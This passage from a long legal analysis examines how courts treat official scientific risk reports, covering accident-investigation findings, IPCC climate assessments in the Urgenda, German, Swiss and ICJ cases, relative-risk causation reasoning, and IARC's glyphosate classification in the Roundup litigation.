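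An opponent can also challenge the report with contrary evidence or insist on its context. The husband of one of the pilots, himself a Navy flight instructor, had written to the investigator disputing the findings. The manufacturer's lawyers questioned him about passages in the letter that seemed to support pilot error, but the trial judge stopped his own lawyer from bringing out the letter's main argument, that the engine had failed. The Supreme Court held that this had given the jury a distorted picture. The same principle protects a panel that hedges its findings, since a party that quotes a report's alarming sentence can expect the other side to read out the qualification that follows. The other side has to raise the omission, however. The investigator had also written that a loss of power remained possible, but the jury never saw that paragraph because the judge had removed it and the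 families did not object.

Legislators can bar a report from evidence entirely. Alan Armstrong Law notes that under a federal statute, "no part" of a National Transportation Safety Board report is admissible in a civil action for damages, although courts admit the factual reports of the Board's investigators. Congress has given no such general protection to health or climate assessments.

### Foreign and international reports

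The public records exception extends beyond American agencies. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed hundreds of miles off course, killing all 269 people on board. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, told its secretary general to investigate. The report suggested that the crew had probably misprogrammed the navigation system, and families suing the airline presented it to a jury.

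Korean Air Lines objected that the ICAO council had never endorsed the report on the disaster. Mikva and Buckley (1991), in *In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of September 1, 1983*, held that it still counted as an official report because the council had formally ordered the investigation and the secretary general had submitted the result as final. The judges were "somewhat more troubled" by its trustworthiness, because some of the evidence came from the Soviet Union, but they upheld the finding of liability. The airline had been allowed to respond with a critical review by ICAO's own technical commission, and it had done so.

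Chinese vitamin C makers sued for fixing prices said that Chinese law had compelled them to do so, and China's commerce ministry supported them in writing. Cogan (2012), in *In re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation*, accepted that the ministry was a public office but excluded its statements because it had written them for the lawsuit and had coordinated strategy with the defendants. The judge also feared that jurors would treat the statements as binding, and thought it unfair to admit them when the ministry's immunity kept its officials from being cross-examined.

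That last objection could be a problem for a UN panel, whose members also have immunity. The rest of the ruling is reassuring for panels that write for governments on a fixed schedule, because it is hard to accuse them of preparing a report for a particular lawsuit.

### Reports in the hands of expert witnesses

Many official risk statements reach a jury through an expert witness. Under Rule 703, an expert may rely on inadmissible material if specialists in the field would reasonably do so. The expert may repeat that material to the jury only if its value in helping jurors assess the opinion substantially outweighs the danger of prejudice. Another rule covers learned treatises, which are publications that an expert or the judge accepts as reliable authorities. A lawyer may read a passage from one aloud but cannot give it to the jurors as an exhibit. Lawyers may therefore have reason to dispute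 whether a report counts as an authority. Schachtman Law's *IARC & the Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a defence lawyer's critique, objects that a judicial handbook calls IARC "authoritative" even though the word has this technical meaning and the court decision cited in the handbook never used it.

The expert must then satisfy Rule 702. Since 1 December 2023 the rule has stated that the party calling an expert must show the judge that the testimony is more likely than not based on sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods. Many judges had been leaving the sufficiency of the facts and the application of the methods to the jury. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), an account by the rules committee's reporter, adds that the committee also wanted judges to exclude opinions that go further than the method allows. The reporter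 had drafted an explicit ban on overstatement. Other members feared constant disputes over words such as "definitely", and the Justice Department opposed the ban, so the committee settled for requiring that the "opinion reflects a reliable application" of the methods.

A court may reject expert testimony that uses an official panel's method to prove what caused one person's illness. The estate of a hospital maintenance worker who died of brain cancer blamed ethylene oxide, a sterilizing gas, and its three experts said they had weighed the evidence as the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) does. According to a summary by the IADC, an association of defence lawyers, the court excluded their testimony. It reasoned that agencies use this method to prevent harm, so they can act on weaker evidence than a claimant needs to prove that a substance more likely than not caused an illness.

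### Courts that weigh instead of exclude

Most courts outside the United States admit official reports and then decide how much weight to give them. England abolished the bar on hearsay evidence in civil cases in 1995. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), a case about the death of a passenger in a vintage biplane, the Court of Appeal admitted the official air accident report, including its expert opinions. An American court would have had to exclude the equivalent American report.

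Civil-law judges in countries such as Germany, France and Italy evaluate evidence freely. They usually decide without a jury, can appoint their own experts, and must give reasons that a higher court can review. One complaint against the trial judge in L'Aquila was that he had appointed no independent seismologists. The International Court of Justice also has no hearsay rule. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, it said that a report's weight depends on the neutrality of its source, the process that produced it, and the quality of its contents. This approach has allowed judges in climate cases to rely heavily on IPCC reports.

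Free evaluation avoids a preliminary dispute over whether a report is admissible, but it also removes a test that might exclude a weak one. A party may learn only from the judgment that the judge found a weak report persuasive. Courts that use free evaluation also often apply a higher standard of proof in civil cases. German judges must be personally convinced of a fact, with enough certainty to silence reasonable doubts without ruling out all doubt, whereas English and American civil courts need only find it more likely than not.

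### Calibrated language and standards of proof

The IPCC uses calibrated language, which assigns fixed probability ranges to certain terms. One of these terms, "more likely than not", is also the English civil standard. The criminal standard, beyond reasonable doubt, has no official number, and judges usually refuse to give one. When Judge Jack Weinstein asked colleagues in a New York federal court in 1978, those who answered put it between 76 and 95 percent. The last column below assumes 90 percent.

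| IPCC term | Probability | More likely than not? | Beyond reasonable doubt, at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Yes | Yes |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Yes | Yes |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Yes | Only just, at the bottom of the range |
| Likely | 66–100% | Yes | Not shown |
| More likely than not | above 50% | Yes | Not shown |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Unclear | No |
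| Unlikely | 0–33% | No | No |

A "likely" finding is enough for an English civil claim but might well fail to convince a German judge. Scientists who hold back a conclusion until they are 95 percent sure are being much stricter than a civil court needs, because they treat a false alarm as worse than a missed effect. A civil court treats a mistake in favour of either side as about equally bad.

A report's probabilities are harder to compare with the legal standard of proof when a case has several steps. Suppose a panel finds it likely that warming intensified a heatwave, and a doctor thinks it likely that the extra heat killed a particular patient. If each probability is 66 percent and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.66 × 0.66, or about 44 percent. Courts generally ask whether each point is more likely than not to be true, so the patient's family could win even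 though at least one of the points is probably false. Legal scholars have argued about this puzzle for decades, and judges avoid it mostly by not using numbers.

The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, according to the amount and quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. These ratings are not probabilities and have no equivalent among the standards of proof. "Low confidence" that storms have become more frequent may mean only that the old records are poor, yet a defendant's lawyer could easily present it as a finding that storms probably have not become more frequent. The closest legal test is Rule 702's requirement that an opinion rest on sufficient facts or data, but a judge can only find that requirement met or unmet, while the IPCC uses five grades.

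### From relative risk to one person's illness

Panels study populations, but a claimant has to prove the cause of one illness. To argue from population data to a single case, lawyers often use relative risk (RR), the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed.

Take 10,000 unexposed people, of whom 100 develop a disease. If the relative risk is 1.41, then 141 of 10,000 similar exposed people will develop it. About 100 of those would have fallen ill anyway, so the exposure accounts for the other 41. If nothing else distinguishes the 141, the chance that the exposure caused any one person's illness is 41 in 141, or 29 percent. In general, the exposed rate is RR times the background rate, and the share of exposed cases due to the exposure is

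(RR − 1) / RR

At a relative risk of 2 the formula gives 50 percent, so a claimant with no other evidence needs a relative risk above 2 to show that causation is more likely than not. In 1995 a federal appeals court ruled that parents who blamed the morning sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

The figure of 1.41 comes from the glyphosate dispute. Luoping Zhang and colleagues reported it in 2019 for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, among the people most exposed to the weedkiller. Their margin of error ran from 1.13 to 1.75, which the formula converts to between 12 and 43 percent. If the formula alone decided the case, a claimant with an average exposure in that group would lose even at the top of the range.

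It seldom is the whole case, because the formula rests on assumptions that may not hold:

- The studies measured a real effect, free of bias and of differences between the two groups.
- The claimant resembles the average exposed person in dose and vulnerability. Someone who sprayed for twenty years may face a much higher relative risk, and someone with another strong risk factor may have a lower probability of causation.
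- The exposure only adds new cases, and does not bring forward illnesses that would have happened later.

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has argued the last point most forcefully. Suppose that, of the 100 people who would have fallen ill anyway, the chemical made 40 ill years earlier. It then harmed 81 of the 141 who fell ill, or 57 percent, though the relative risk is still 1.41. Population studies usually cannot tell how often this happens. The formula therefore gives something closer to a minimum, and a court is mistaken if it treats a relative risk below 2 as proof that the exposure probably did not cause the illness. The claimant still has the burden of proof, though, and does not meet it by showing only that the true figure might exceed 50 percent.

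Even a correct formula denies damages to some people who were harmed and awards them to others who were not. At a relative risk of 1.41, none of the 141 patients receives damages, although 41 were harmed. At 2.1, all 210 receive damages, although 100 would have been ill anyway. Some legal systems depart from the rule for this reason. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), asbestos exposure at work had raised a woman's risk of mesothelioma, a cancer, by only 18 percent, which the formula converts to a 15 percent chance that the exposure caused her illness. The UK Supreme Court upheld her family's award because English law allows victims of this particular disease to recover damages from an employer that materially increased their risk. American nuclear weapons workers with cancer qualify for federal compensation if the upper end of a wide margin of error around the estimated chance of causation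 reaches 50 percent.

### The fight over the judges' manual

American judges can learn this kind of reasoning from the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education body, produces with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. *Scientists Condemn Removal of Climate Chapter from US Judges Reference Manual* reports more than 1,300 citations of the manual since 1994. The fourth edition, published on 31 December 2025, had new chapters on artificial intelligence and climate science.

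On 29 January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general asked the center to withdraw the climate chapter. Some of them had also asked Congress to investigate the center and perhaps cut its funding, according to E&E News' *Climate science removed from judicial manual after GOP complaints*. On 6 February the center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied in one sentence, without giving a reason, that the center had omitted the chapter, according to Bloomberg Government.

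The attorneys general complained that Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, who wrote the chapter, belonged to a Columbia University centre on climate law and had ignored dissenters, such as those who wrote a 2025 Energy Department report. Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* notes that a federal judge had ruled that the department broke the law in issuing that report. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, compared the demand for equal time to including people who believe the Earth is flat. Wentz and Horton replied that scientists and judges had reviewed their chapter as strictly as any other.

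The National Academies at first kept the chapter online. In July President Trump told officials to look at the Academies' funding, and on 7 August the Academies took the chapter down while they reviewed how it had been written. They said the review concerned the process and was "not about the validity of climate science", according to *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026).

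A more serious complaint emerged in late September, when House Judiciary Committee staff published emails about the drafting. Pielke (2026), a critic, writes in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* that the Academies had first invited Michael Burger, a lawyer whose clients were suing oil companies. In 2023, the Federal Judicial Center told Burger that this work made it inadvisable for him to be an author. He agreed, but kept helping "behind the scenes". Pielke also found that over 40 percent of the text on attributing extreme weather came from an article Burger had led.

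A neutral manual should not have had a lawyer from one side of pending cases as an undisclosed contributor, and judges are entitled to know about it. That does not make the chapter's science wrong, and the center cannot have publicly relied on the emails, which came out almost eight months after it acted. The center withdrew the chapter without explanation, so judges could not tell whether it had found an error or a conflict of interest, or only wanted to avoid political damage. The withdrawal did not change what evidence is admissible, since the manual is background reading and climate experts can still testify. But without the chapter, judges depend more on what the parties' lawyers tell them.

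### Reports on AI

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether to admit the *International AI Safety Report* or the UN panel's report. In an American court, the UN report would fit the public-records exception better, because the General Assembly ordered it by resolution, much as ICAO's council ordered the airliner investigation. An opponent would point to the word "preliminary" in the title of the panel's first report, because a New York court refused to treat an interim report that was still open to revision as an agency's findings. A party offering the *International AI Safety Report* would have to argue that it is in some sense a record of the British government, which provides its secretariat.

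Both reports mainly review other people's research. That would not matter much if a party wanted to prove something already observed, such as that a type of model can help find software flaws. But a probability of a future catastrophe is much harder to describe as the result of a factual investigation. The Navy officer was investigating a past event and had wreckage and eyewitnesses.

An expert witness could present the number instead, but would have to show the judge that a reliable method produced it. In cross-examination, the opposing lawyer would probably ask how often earlier forecasts made the same way were right, and for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, there is no record to check.

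## IPCC findings in climate cases

The IPCC is supposed to inform governments about climate change without telling them what to do. Yet in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court required the state to cut emissions by a percentage taken from an IPCC report, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice used IPCC reports to explain what states owe one another. IPCC findings became part of these legal duties in several steps, and governments took the first ones themselves.

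### How governments came to own the findings

Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but governments approve each report's Summary for Policymakers line by line. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes this process from her own observation of IPCC plenary sessions. Delegates spend about a week going through the text with the authors, who propose new wording when somebody objects. A sentence passes when nobody else asks to speak. Governments can weaken a sentence or agree to delete it, but the IPCC would face severe criticism if they forced a change on the authors. When delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report, the authors threatened to resign, and a compromise followed the next day.

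This control over the wording makes it harder for governments to disown the findings. The IPCC's chair told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the report they had approved. A government can hardly dispute a sentence in court after its delegates have accepted it word by word. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming but had the minutes record that approval did not mean endorsement of all the findings.

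In 1990 the IPCC reported that a major part of the emissions then affecting the atmosphere came from industrialised countries, and the preamble to the 1992 UN climate convention repeated this finding. The 2015 Paris Agreement requires countries to cut emissions in line with the "best available science". Because this duty depends on the most reliable current findings, it can become stricter without a new treaty. According to *The Politics of Approval*, a study of the IPCC's approval sessions, the agreement in effect gave the IPCC the job of supplying this science.

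### The Dutch 25 percent

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the state on behalf of the country's residents. It wanted 2020 emissions to be 25 to 40 percent below 1990 levels. That range came from the IPCC's 2007 assessment, which gave it as the cut developed countries would need to make, as a group, for a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The range appeared in a chapter and a technical summary but not in the Summary for Policymakers, so governments had not approved it line by line. They later took it up at successive UN climate conferences.

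In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court agreed with the government that the IPCC's range for emission cuts was not binding in itself (paragraph 7.1). The court based the state's duty to cut emissions on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects life, the home and family life and requires states to take suitable measures against a "real and immediate risk" that they know about. It read "immediate" as meaning that the risk directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm is decades away (5.2.2). The government accepted the scientific facts and the urgent need to cut emissions, so its knowledge of the risk was not in dispute (4.8).

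That reasoning obliged the Netherlands to do "its part" (5.7.1) but did not establish how much that was. The judges wrote that politicians in principle decide a country's share, but that a court can enforce the minimum when states and scientists agree widely enough on what it is (6.3). They borrowed this method from the European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the convention partly by looking for "common ground" in other international texts, including non-binding ones.

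The judges found common ground in the conference decisions that had repeated the 25 to 40 percent range (7.2.11). They also counted the government's own record against it. The Netherlands had aimed for a 30 percent cut until 2011, and in 2009 a minister had written that a cut of 25 to 40 percent was necessary for a credible path to the 2°C target. The government then lowered its goal to the EU's 20 percent without giving a scientific reason. The judges concluded that 25 percent was "an absolute minimum" (7.5.1).

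The government met the target by the end of 2020, according to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands*, but emissions rose above that level again in later years, partly because pandemic lockdowns had ended.

### Carbon budgets in Germany and Switzerland

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a given level. In 2018 the IPCC estimated that 420 billion tonnes remained at the end of 2017 for a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C.

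Germany's climate act of 2019 required a 55 percent cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030. Residents of German islands and coasts, some of them children, were among those who challenged it. In *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the act violated fundamental rights because it lacked sufficient rules for reductions after 2030.

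The judges cited the IPCC's global carbon budget of 420 billion tonnes and, as Clean Energy Wire reported, a German government advisory council's estimate that the country's share was 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. The emissions that the 2019 act allowed up to 2030 would have used up most of that share, forcing people to make drastic cuts in the 2030s. Because almost everything people do causes emissions, those cuts would have severely restricted their freedom, and the judges used the budget to treat that restriction as a consequence of the act.

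The court did not order the government to keep within the budget, however. It found no breach of the duty to protect people up to 2030, as the Ecologic Institute explained, and Buser (2022) attributed the limited outcome to uncertainty about Germany's allowable share. Estimates of that share varied widely. Dividing the global budget of 420 billion tonnes by population would give Germany, with about 1.1 percent of the world's people, about 4.6 billion tonnes. Germany emitted about 1.5 billion in 2018 and 2019, leaving about 3.1 billion from 2020. One group of complainants asked for a similar limit of 3.465 billion tonnes. The advisory council's figure was almost twice as large, mainly because it allowed for warming of up to 1.75°C. The IPCC can calculate a budget for either temperature, but it cannot determine which one Germany must respect, or that countries should share the budget by population.

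Germany's parliament responded within months by raising the 2030 target to 65 percent.

The European Court of Human Rights used the idea of a carbon budget in a similar way in *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), a case brought by an association of older Swiss women who feared worsening heatwaves. In paragraph 436, the judges accepted that climate change seriously threatens human rights, that states know this and can act, and that the risks would be lower if warming were limited to 1.5°C. These were IPCC findings, and Switzerland did not contest them.

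Paragraph 550 requires a government to have a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality and to quantify its remaining emissions, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method. The Swiss government argued that no established method existed for calculating a national budget. The judges rejected this argument, partly because of the German decision, and found that Switzerland had failed to quantify its limits (573). They did not set a figure themselves. Requiring a state to publish its own calculation is easier to defend than imposing one, but a government can satisfy the requirement with generous assumptions. The Swiss parliament still objected, declaring that the country was already doing enough.

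### When knowledge triggers a state's duty

These three cases concerned what a government owes the people in its own country. States also owe one another a duty to prevent significant environmental harm beyond their borders. The standard is due diligence. A state must use the means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm, and its conduct is judged partly by what it knew.

The ICJ's best-known account of this kind of duty is its 2007 judgment in the *Bosnian Genocide* case. The court found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had failed to use its influence over the Bosnian Serb forces to prevent it. According to paragraph 431, the duty to act begins when a state learns, or "should normally have learned", of a serious risk. A government therefore cannot escape the duty by avoiding the evidence, and it cannot wait to act until the harm is certain.

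Under paragraph 430, a state also cannot excuse itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. However, a state can breach its duty to prevent a harm without owing compensation. Bosnia received none because it had not shown with sufficient certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had tried to stop it (462).

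The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied due diligence to climate change in a May 2024 advisory opinion requested by a group of small island states. It advised that greenhouse gas emissions pollute the sea, and it judged the risk by combining how probable or foreseeable the harm is with how severe it would be (paragraph 239). Both were high on the IPCC's evidence, so the tribunal described the standard of care as stringent (paragraph 241).

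The International Court of Justice adopted both points in the advisory opinion it gave the UN General Assembly in July 2025. The judges relied mainly on IPCC reports because the participants agreed that these reports were the best available science (paragraph 74). The participants included the United States, Russia and Kuwait, which had joined Saudi Arabia in refusing to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C at the 2018 UN climate conference.

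The participants agreed about the science, so the judges did not have to choose between competing experts. The judges did meet privately with the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, and eight other climate scientists in November 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*. An American trial lawyer would object that nobody could cross-examine the scientists, but that would matter more if any participant had disputed the findings.

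Under the opinion, a state already fails to show due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" (294). The standard is more demanding when there is generally recognised evidence that significant harm is highly probable (283), and it can rise further as knowledge improves (284). States must also actively look for the information they need, though a poor state may have an excuse if it lacks the capacity to get that information or act on it.

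The judges considered the risk from climate change "indisputably established" (137). They read the decisions of the 2021 and 2023 climate conferences as agreements on what the Paris Agreement means, and concluded that 1.5°C is its primary temperature goal (224). The IPCC had shown that the harm would be greater at 2°C, but the governments' decisions gave the 1.5°C goal its legal force. A government that fails to protect the climate, including by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, may be acting unlawfully (427).

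The judges left the question of when the duty began to future cases against particular states (97). They noted that a 1979 expert conference found it "plausible" that carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere, and that scientists meeting in 1985 thought greenhouse gases "likely" to be the most important cause of climate change over the next century (53, 56). A country claiming compensation would want the earliest possible date, since about 58 percent of human emissions up to 2019 came before 1990.

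They also divided causation into two parts (437). The first is whether climate change caused an event or trend, such as a heatwave or sea level rise, which IPCC findings can often settle. The second is how much of the damage a particular state caused. The IPCC's 2023 report gives cumulative emissions only by region, although other studies give them by country (429). Even with national figures, a claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the state's unlawful conduct and its own loss (436). IPCC reports help much more with proving a breach than with winning compensation. The opinion is not binding, but national courts and claimants can rely on its reasoning.

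### Are judges turning science into law?

The Dutch government objected that an IPCC scenario only calculates what would follow from certain assumptions, and that nobody had agreed to be bound by it. *The Politics of Approval* gives this objection some support. It traces the table containing the 25 to 40 percent range into the Bali negotiations and reports that the table's approach to sharing the burden was ultimately rejected.

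The Supreme Court answered that the state had repeatedly endorsed the range and could not explain why a smaller cut would be enough. This is a good reason for making the government justify its 20 percent target, but a weaker one for fixing the Dutch share at 25 percent, since the range applied to developed countries as a group. The judges applied it to the Netherlands because each state has its own responsibility, and because the Netherlands, a rich country with high emissions per person, had given no reason for doing less than the average (7.3.2, 7.3.5). A poorer developed country might have had a good reason for doing less.

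Judges also have to choose between scenarios. The government argued that newer scenarios in the IPCC's 2013–14 assessment had made the old range out of date. Of those for staying below 2°C, 87 percent assumed that people would later remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to rely on them because no technology could do this on a sufficient scale, and it considered basing policy on them irresponsible (7.2.5). The judges were making a technical forecast and deciding how much risk was acceptable, and neither is obviously a court's job. But the government had offered no detailed alternative, saying only that there "are certainly possibilities" for faster cuts after 2020 (7.4.6). It would have been much harder to overrule if it had presented a detailed and credible plan.

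A judge who adopts an IPCC carbon budget also adopts a probability of staying below 1.5°C. The IPCC's budget of 420 billion tonnes of CO2 gives a two-in-three chance, and its budget of 580 billion gives an even chance. How much safety people are entitled to is a legal and political question, and a judge who adopts the smaller budget has answered it, perhaps without noticing.

Governments have a clear motive to weaken the IPCC's wording if they expect it to be used against them in court, and De Pryck notes that campaign groups have begun using the approved summaries as legal evidence. But her account contains no example of a delegate opposing a sentence because of a lawsuit. She attributes the disputes over the summaries to the UN climate negotiations. In 2014, for instance, governments fought over a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income, because it affected the bargaining that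 led to the Paris Agreement.

Such disputes are also older than the lawsuits. At the 1990 session that approved the IPCC's first synthesis report, American delegates wanted the uncertainties stressed, and the meeting ended at four in the morning with delegates shouting at one another. Litigation may well have added to the pressure since then, but the delegates most worried about lawsuits would probably be those who already wanted weaker wording for other reasons. It would be hard to separate the two motives without records of governments' instructions to their delegates.

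### The American counter-movement

The United States government has tried to change the official account of the science. In July 2025 the Energy Department published the dissenting report that Republican attorneys general later cited in their complaint about the judges' manual. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen its five authors, who argued that carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than commonly believed. On the day the report came out, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited it in a proposal to repeal the agency's 2009 "endangerment finding", an official risk statement that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles.

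The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over how the department had produced the report. A 1972 law requires federal advisory committees to have a balanced membership, meet in public and open their records. The department disbanded the group in September 2025, but on 30 January 2026 William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled that the department had broken this law. He did not have to decide whether the group's five members were right about the climate.

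The EPA completed the repeal on 12 February 2026 without relying on the report, arguing instead that Congress had never given it the power to regulate vehicles because of global climate change. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court within days. Not relying on the report probably made the repeal easier to defend, since the agency no longer had to persuade judges that five researchers understood the evidence better than the bodies they disagreed with.

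On 7 January 2026 President Trump had also ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. American delegates will therefore not approve future summaries, and the government can say it never accepted them. But it already knew the findings in the summaries of 2021 to 2023, which American delegates helped approve, and under the ICJ's test a state is responsible for what it should have learned as well as for what it admits knowing. Another country would still struggle to bring a case at the ICJ, because the United States does not accept the court's general jurisdiction.

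The repeal may have more effect in American courts, where it could hurt the oil companies that cities and states are suing over climate damage. One of the companies' defences has been that the EPA's power to regulate greenhouse gases rules out such suits. That is harder to argue now that the agency denies having much of that power.

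## The IARC classification of glyphosate in court

In June 2026 Monsanto persuaded the US Supreme Court that federal regulation bars many state-law suits over its weedkiller Roundup. Patients suing the company had relied on IARC's 2015 classification of glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, as probably carcinogenic. Monsanto cited the EPA's view that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. Oil companies have made a similar argument about federal regulation in the climate cases.

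### What "probably carcinogenic" means

In March 2015, 17 experts from 11 countries met at IARC in Lyon for eight days to assess five pesticides. They put glyphosate in Group 2A, the second-highest of IARC's categories, for reasons IARC later explained in a Q&A. The evidence from people was "limited", by which IARC means that studies had found a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma but could not rule out chance or other explanations. The evidence from animals was "sufficient", because mice given higher doses of pure glyphosate developed more tumours. The group also found "strong" evidence that glyphosate damages genetic material.

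Aaron Blair, the retired National Cancer Institute scientist who chaired the IARC group, told Alabama Public Radio (2015) that the classification was a hazard assessment. The group did not estimate how many users would get cancer.

About two in 100 Americans develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma during their lives. If glyphosate caused the entire 41 percent increase that Zhang and colleagues later found among the most exposed people, and the increase lasted for life, the risk for someone in that group would be a little under three in 100. The Group 2A classification is compatible with that risk, a much higher one, or an effect too small to measure.

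The classification did not make mass litigation inevitable. The experts also put two other pesticides, malathion and diazinon, in Group 2A at the same meeting, and nothing like the Roundup litigation followed. Roundup had a rich manufacturer and millions of users, many of them home gardeners who could remember buying it.

### Why the EPA disagreed

In 2017 the EPA concluded that glyphosate is "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". On its page *Glyphosate*, the EPA attributes its disagreement with IARC to the difference between hazard and risk. If so, both bodies could be right.

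The different questions explain only part of the disagreement, because regulators also read the evidence differently. European Union assessors, who also found that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, had the same published studies of people as IARC. According to *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, a comparison of the two assessments, the EU assessors considered the results too contradictory to count even as "limited" evidence. They therefore disagreed with IARC about the strength of the evidence, which is what IARC grades.

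The bodies also used different studies of animals and cells. IARC accepts only public data that outsiders can check in detail, so it left out some industry studies available only as summary tables. The EU assessors had the full industry reports, which covered more rats and mice. They found that the tumours were inconsistent between studies and sexes and appeared only at very high doses. IARC replied that cancers had appeared in animals with no signs of poisoning, and that some were of types very rare in untreated animals. To assess genetic damage, regulators relied mostly on industry tests, only about 1 percent of which were positive, according to *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*.

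IARC's rule lets anyone check its reasoning but can exclude competent studies. Regulators see more data, but much of it comes from companies that want to sell the product, and independent scientists cannot easily examine it.

The EPA's conclusion, which the agency adopted in a 2020 interim decision on glyphosate, has also been challenged in court. In June 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the human health part of the decision, finding that the EPA had not followed its own guidelines for assessing cancer. The EPA withdrew the whole decision that September. It maintains that the withdrawal does not make its conclusion wrong, and it has never required a cancer warning on Roundup.

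### California's cancer warning

California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about chemicals on a state list, which must include those that IARC identifies as causing cancer in people or animals. The state therefore added glyphosate in July 2017 without assessing it independently. Monsanto and a group of farming organisations sued before the duty to warn took effect.

The challengers to California's cancer warning for glyphosate relied on the First Amendment. A government can usually make a business state plain and uncontroversial facts about its product, but it needs a much stronger justification to make the business express a disputed opinion. With the standard warning, businesses would have told customers that California knew glyphosate to cause cancer. A federal judge, William Shubb, blocked the requirement in 2018 and made that order permanent in 2020, because nearly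 every regulator that had examined glyphosate disagreed with the warning's claim.

California then proposed wording that reported both IARC's classification and the EPA's contrary finding. In November 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also rejected this wording, two to one. The majority thought customers would still conclude from it that glyphosate was unsafe, a claim that was at best disputed.

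The ruling is hard on a state that wanted to describe a scientific disagreement accurately. It also makes the legal force of one official risk statement depend on whether other official bodies have contradicted it. If the EPA and its foreign counterparts had never assessed glyphosate, California would have had a much better chance of requiring the warning.

### Could IARC's finding prove causation?

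After the classification, people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma began suing Monsanto across the United States. Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco took charge of the federal cases, which numbered more than 400 by July 2018. He first had to decide whether a reasonable jury could find that glyphosate causes the disease at doses people might realistically receive. Every federal case would have ended there if the plaintiffs had not had at least one reliable expert opinion that it does.

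In *In re Roundup Prods. Liab. Litig.* (2018), Chhabria held that IARC's classification could not meet this requirement, because IARC's "probably" did not match the civil standard of proof and IARC had not assessed realistic doses. Chhabria called IARC's assessment "too limited and too abstract" to fully serve the plaintiffs' purposes, and observed that a substance can deserve preventive measures and further study before there is enough evidence for a verdict.

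Chhabria considered the evidence from human studies "rather weak". Some studies had found a slight or moderate link, while the largest and most recent suggested none. He still let three of the plaintiffs' experts testify, because they had gone beyond IARC's question and formed their own opinions about whether glyphosate causes lymphoma in people. Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions discouraged judges from excluding an opinion merely because it was shaky. Chhabria called the question very close, and a judge applying the stricter wording of Rule 702 in force since 2023 might exclude the testimony.

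### Three verdicts

Three California juries found against Monsanto in 2018 and 2019. The plaintiffs were Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper who sprayed glyphosate products at work; Edwin Hardeman, who used Roundup on his own land; and Alva and Alberta Pilliod, a married couple who both had non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

| Case | Jury's award | After the trial judge's reduction | After appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
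| Johnson (2018) | $289.2 million | $78.5 million | $20.5 million |
| Hardeman (2019) | $80.3 million | $25.3 million | $25.3 million |
| Pilliod (2019) | $2.055 billion | $86.7 million | $86.7 million |

Most of the money was punitive damages, which punish a defendant's conduct. They made up $250 million of Johnson's award and $2 billion of the Pilliods'. Judges cut them because the US Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. The appeal court also reduced Johnson's compensation, partly because the jury had awarded him money for decades of life he was likely to lose, which California law did not allow.

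Hardeman's case is the best guide to what jurors made of the science. Chhabria split the trial in two, so the jury found that Roundup was a substantial cause of Hardeman's cancer before hearing most of the evidence about Monsanto's behaviour. Anger at the company therefore explains less of that verdict than it may in the other two cases. Chhabria later refused Monsanto a new trial, and wrote in *Pretrial Order No. 159* (2019) that the evidence on causation was no weaker at trial than it had been beforehand.

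These cases were a poor guide to later verdicts. Bayer, the German company that bought Monsanto in 2018, counted favourable outcomes in 17 of the 25 trials before October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms* (2026).

### Pressure on IARC and its experts

In 2016, Monsanto's lawyers in the glyphosate lawsuits subpoenaed American members of the IARC working group for drafts, emails and notes, while others filed public-records requests with the members' universities. IARC told its experts that the drafts and deliberations belonged to the agency and asked them not to release these materials. When Reuters reported this, IARC's critics accused it of secrecy.

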